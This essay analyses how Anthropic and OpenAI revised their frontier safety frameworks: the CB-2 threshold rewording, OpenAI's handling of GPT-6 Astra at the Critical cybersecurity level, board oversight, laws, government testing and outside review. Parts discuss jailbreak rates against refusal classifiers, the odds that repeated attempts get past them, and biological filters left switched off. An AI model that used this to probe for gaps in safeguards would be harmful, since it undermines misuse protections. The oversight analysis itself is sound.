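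Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's spirit. That is a good reason not to make an empty promise about the higher levels, but a weaker reason to drop the promise altogether. Anthropic had already put the ASL-3 protections in place unilaterally, at what it called reasonable cost, so it could have kept a duty to pause if those protections failed and given up only the duties it thought it couldn't meet.

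Critics saw the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the loss of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop as one of its failings. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including its support for California's SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biology questions and its delay of Mythos. These choices suggest that Anthropic will sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, but they don't show what it would do if its safeguards fell behind and a pause threatened its position. In April 2026 the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

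The public goals have had some effect. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or beat everything its bug bounty participants found. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself. Goals can lead to useful work without being binding, but missing one does not prevent the company from releasing a model.

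### Old and new wording of CB-2

Version 3.0 also introduced the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic reworded on 26 May 2026. To meet the threshold, a model originally had to "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. It now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise.

| Date | Whom the model helps | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
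| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially uplift weapons development, for example by speeding up existing work |
| February 2026 | Attackers such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | Significantly help with novel weapons |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Replace the specialist, from the weapon's design to its deployment |

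The three versions would cover different models. Colleague, the imaginary model that greatly speeds up experts' work, would have met the 2025 threshold if it substantially accelerated a state programme, even one making known weapons. Under the February wording, it would have met the threshold if it gave an expert-backed team significant help with a sufficiently dangerous novel weapon. Since May, it meets the threshold only if the team can use it in place of a world-leading specialist.

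Similarly, a model that helps less than a specialist would, but still quadruples a team's chance of success, does not reach the current threshold. It would probably have reached the February one.

Anthropic described the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, quotes Anthropic's explanation from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic believed its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

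That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the two thresholds are equivalent, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would need to argue that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. Claude Mythos 5 makes this hard to believe. In June, Anthropic judged it to be below CB-2 while stating that, without safeguards, it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That description is very close to the wording Anthropic had just replaced.

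thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and excludes other ways it might contribute to a novel weapon. A model might, for example, make a team that already has a specialist much more likely to succeed.

Anthropic can fairly reply that "significantly help" was too vague. Nearly any strong model gives a team of biologists significant help, and a threshold that every new model crosses can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The new wording specifies a particular obstacle, so testers have something definite to look for. But Anthropic could have had both advantages and kept the old threshold by adding the new one above it, in which case it would have had to acknowledge that Mythos 5 had crossed the old one.

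The timing also raises suspicion, because Anthropic had presumably begun testing Mythos 5 when it changed the wording. It had earlier narrowed its security standard for insiders eight days before it first had to meet that standard. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, and it added protections to the public version anyway. A developer could avoid such suspicion by judging a model already in testing by both the old and new wording, and using the new wording alone only for models it starts testing later.

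### OpenAI's move from four levels to two

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept only two of the original four levels, High and Critical. The first version required a model's score after safeguards to be "medium" or below. The new version replaced that rule with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is better in some ways, because it takes account of measures such as vetting customers, which don't change how a model answers a test. But the framework no longer has a named level to which the risk must fall.

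OpenAI can also drop whole categories. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological capability to its research list and removed persuasion from the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called the company's argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive".

When OpenAI published that version, it stated that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. This did not contradict the earlier statement, because OpenAI had also warned that such systems were close. But the framework, written before any model had reached its thresholds, was soon in constant use.

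OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company needed a broader approach, covering training as well as release, because models had become capable of causing harm while still in development. OpenAI has changed its practices faster than the framework's text. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. Yet in late October the April 2025 version still defined Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

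### What happened when Astra reached Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the framework's strictest rule, which requires development to halt at the Critical threshold. The rule applies to cybersecurity as well as biology.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools.

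Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

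Development slowed for several weeks, but OpenAI never stopped all of it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". OpenAI attributed the most drastic step, the two-week pause, to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, so the pause wasn't a response to the threshold.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The halt lasts only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards, and OpenAI decides what a Critical standard is. Once it had set stricter requirements, it could argue that any work meeting them was allowed. On a stricter reading, the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered everything, because OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. It had followed that practice in biology since ChatGPT agent. The formal designation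 came 25 days after the first warning, and the safeguards were ready by then, so OpenAI never had a model it had declared Critical without safeguards it considered adequate.

About nine weeks after OpenAI first designated a model Critical, the highest level on its scale, the rating triggered certain safeguards and access rules but was no longer a reason to stop. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and charged developers half the price of the previous Terra model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that a more permissive model had gone to a small group of vetted customers.

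### What this suggests for biology

If a model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI would probably respond similarly, with a partial pause, tighter controls, a public version that refuses more, and a less restricted version for approved organisations. It already offers two such versions of a model at High, the level below Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October and rated High. It has the same weights as Astra, and OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it.

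On OpenAI's Gryphon test of knowledge about biological threats, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Because the two models share their weights, Astra's lower score presumably reflects its refusals and not a lack of knowledge. An organisation that wants access to GPT-Rosalind-6 must show that it has a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and control over its users. Qualified people must review the model's output before it informs experiments. Government bodies working on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence can apply through a separate route.

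The cybersecurity precedent may still be a poor guide to biology, where the evidence would be much less clear. OpenAI could watch Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Nobody can safely or legally run the equivalent test in biology, so a model might remain in the "cannot rule out" stage for many months. A literal halt would then cost OpenAI far more than it did in August, and the company would have a strong motive to read the rule narrowly or reword the threshold.

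Defenders are also in a weaker position in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. A company can distribute a software fix to most users quickly. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so releasing a dangerous biological model early would give defenders less of an advantage.

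Gaps in the safeguards would also matter more. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, so classifiers and monitoring have to catch the other 8.5%. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. That may be tolerable when other layers catch most of the requests that get through and victims can repair the damage, but it is much harder to accept for a threshold meant for weapons that could kill millions.

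### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, senior management can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The board created the committee in May 2024. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns.

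It is less clear how often the committee gets involved. In its November 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group and the committee "may" review and oversee its decisions at each stage, so some decisions might not reach them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold. Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. These powers let the Trust have a judgement examined but don't by themselves let it reverse one. As of mid-August, the Trust had not asked for an audit, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

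Employees are another check, since they may be the only people who know that a test was weak or a safeguard was off. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and in February 2026 the company added more ways to do so, including informal inquiries by people who aren't sure a breach has occurred.

Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin reports that the company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. The lapse was less dangerous than the same gap in a public product would have been, because contractors are a much smaller group and better known to the company. Still, Anthropic had not properly accounted for the lapse when it assessed its own safeguards in February. Its regular risk reports gave it an occasion to correct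 the mistake publicly, but the public had no other way to learn of it.

### What the law requires

Several governments now require developers of the most advanced models to have a framework. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice require these developers to create and publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

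OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety and security framework under the EU code. In line with SB 53 and the code, it covers the risk that models could enable chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to start an attack or by greatly increasing the damage they could do.

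The framework's harm figures, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, define how severe an event must be to count, but not how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. One company could act when a model gives a novice a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an event, while another could wait until the chance is 1 in 100, and each could publish a framework that explained its choice. Computing power also helps determine which models the legal regimes cover, but the developer still sets the capability level that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI set it by reusing its own definitions of High and Critical.

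Nuclear weapons show how much discretion this leaves developers. OpenAI's risk category includes them, but its upper two tiers mention only chemical and biological threats. The company cites secrecy and the physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, and promises further research. That explanation is reasonable, but the omission means OpenAI can meet a duty to consider CBRN risk without setting any level of nuclear capability at which it would act.

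The legal framework adds mainly procedure:

- Before release, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that conclusion invalid.
- It decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, where the EU's rules apply.
- It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.
- It publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.
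- It reports serious incidents to the authorities when the law requires it.

The board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary receive material changes for oversight, and the Irish board oversees these risks for EU purposes. A company can still change a threshold, but it has to do so openly and give a reason. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most changes to its policy, so this duty would have made little difference to the dispute over CB-2. It could matter more for a developer that wants to change its rules quietly.

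Both companies keep a legal framework separate from the voluntary one. Calvin criticised Anthropic for being the first to do this, with what he considered a weaker document that contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Keeping the two separate may encourage companies to set more ambitious goals, because they can aim beyond what the law requires without being sued for falling short. But regulators may not be able to enforce the promises people cite most often, such as OpenAI's rule on halting development.

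These laws may change. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in 2026, would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to thezvi. The same blogger's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei has since set out minimum elements for any AI legislation and opposed broad preemption, where federal law displaces state rules.

### Testing by governments

The US government has begun to examine models before release, but only with the developers' consent. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results,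 or even disclose whether a developer took part.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process productive. He expected work with government institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important as models improve. His remarks don't show whether the American testers looked at biology, what level would have worried them, or whether they agreed with OpenAI that Astra was below Critical in that area. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to publish the framework.

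Some secrecy is justified because the tests may draw on classified knowledge and a detailed list of what officials look for might help an attacker. But officials could still announce that they tested a model for biological risk and whether they accepted the developer's rating. Until they do, their work may improve a company's decision, but it gives the public no independent reason to trust that decision.

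### Independent reviewers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers must know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review in February 2026, but the company was already testing the process.

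In one of them, METR (2026) examined the part of the February report on risks from automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and its answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes Anthropic intended to make, so readers could see what the company first wrote and how it planned to revise it.

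METR's review is a good template for reviewing a capability judgement, but it did not cover biology. The comparable check on CB-2 was MCNAIR's review of the expert-based decision on Mythos 5.1. A reviewer with access to the experts' individual ratings could also assess whether a different panel would have reached the same verdict. That would test the weakest part of Anthropic's case more directly than another automated benchmark would.

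The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment. An AI model may catch errors that people miss, but a review by a model that Anthropic trained isn't independent.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is independent in a different way, since the institute chose which companies to grade and what to look for. Its method works well for comparing what companies have promised and disclosed, and for finding gaps such as the lack of quantitative thresholds it reported. It can't show whether Anthropic was right about Mythos 5, because that depends on test results and threat models that the company has kept private.
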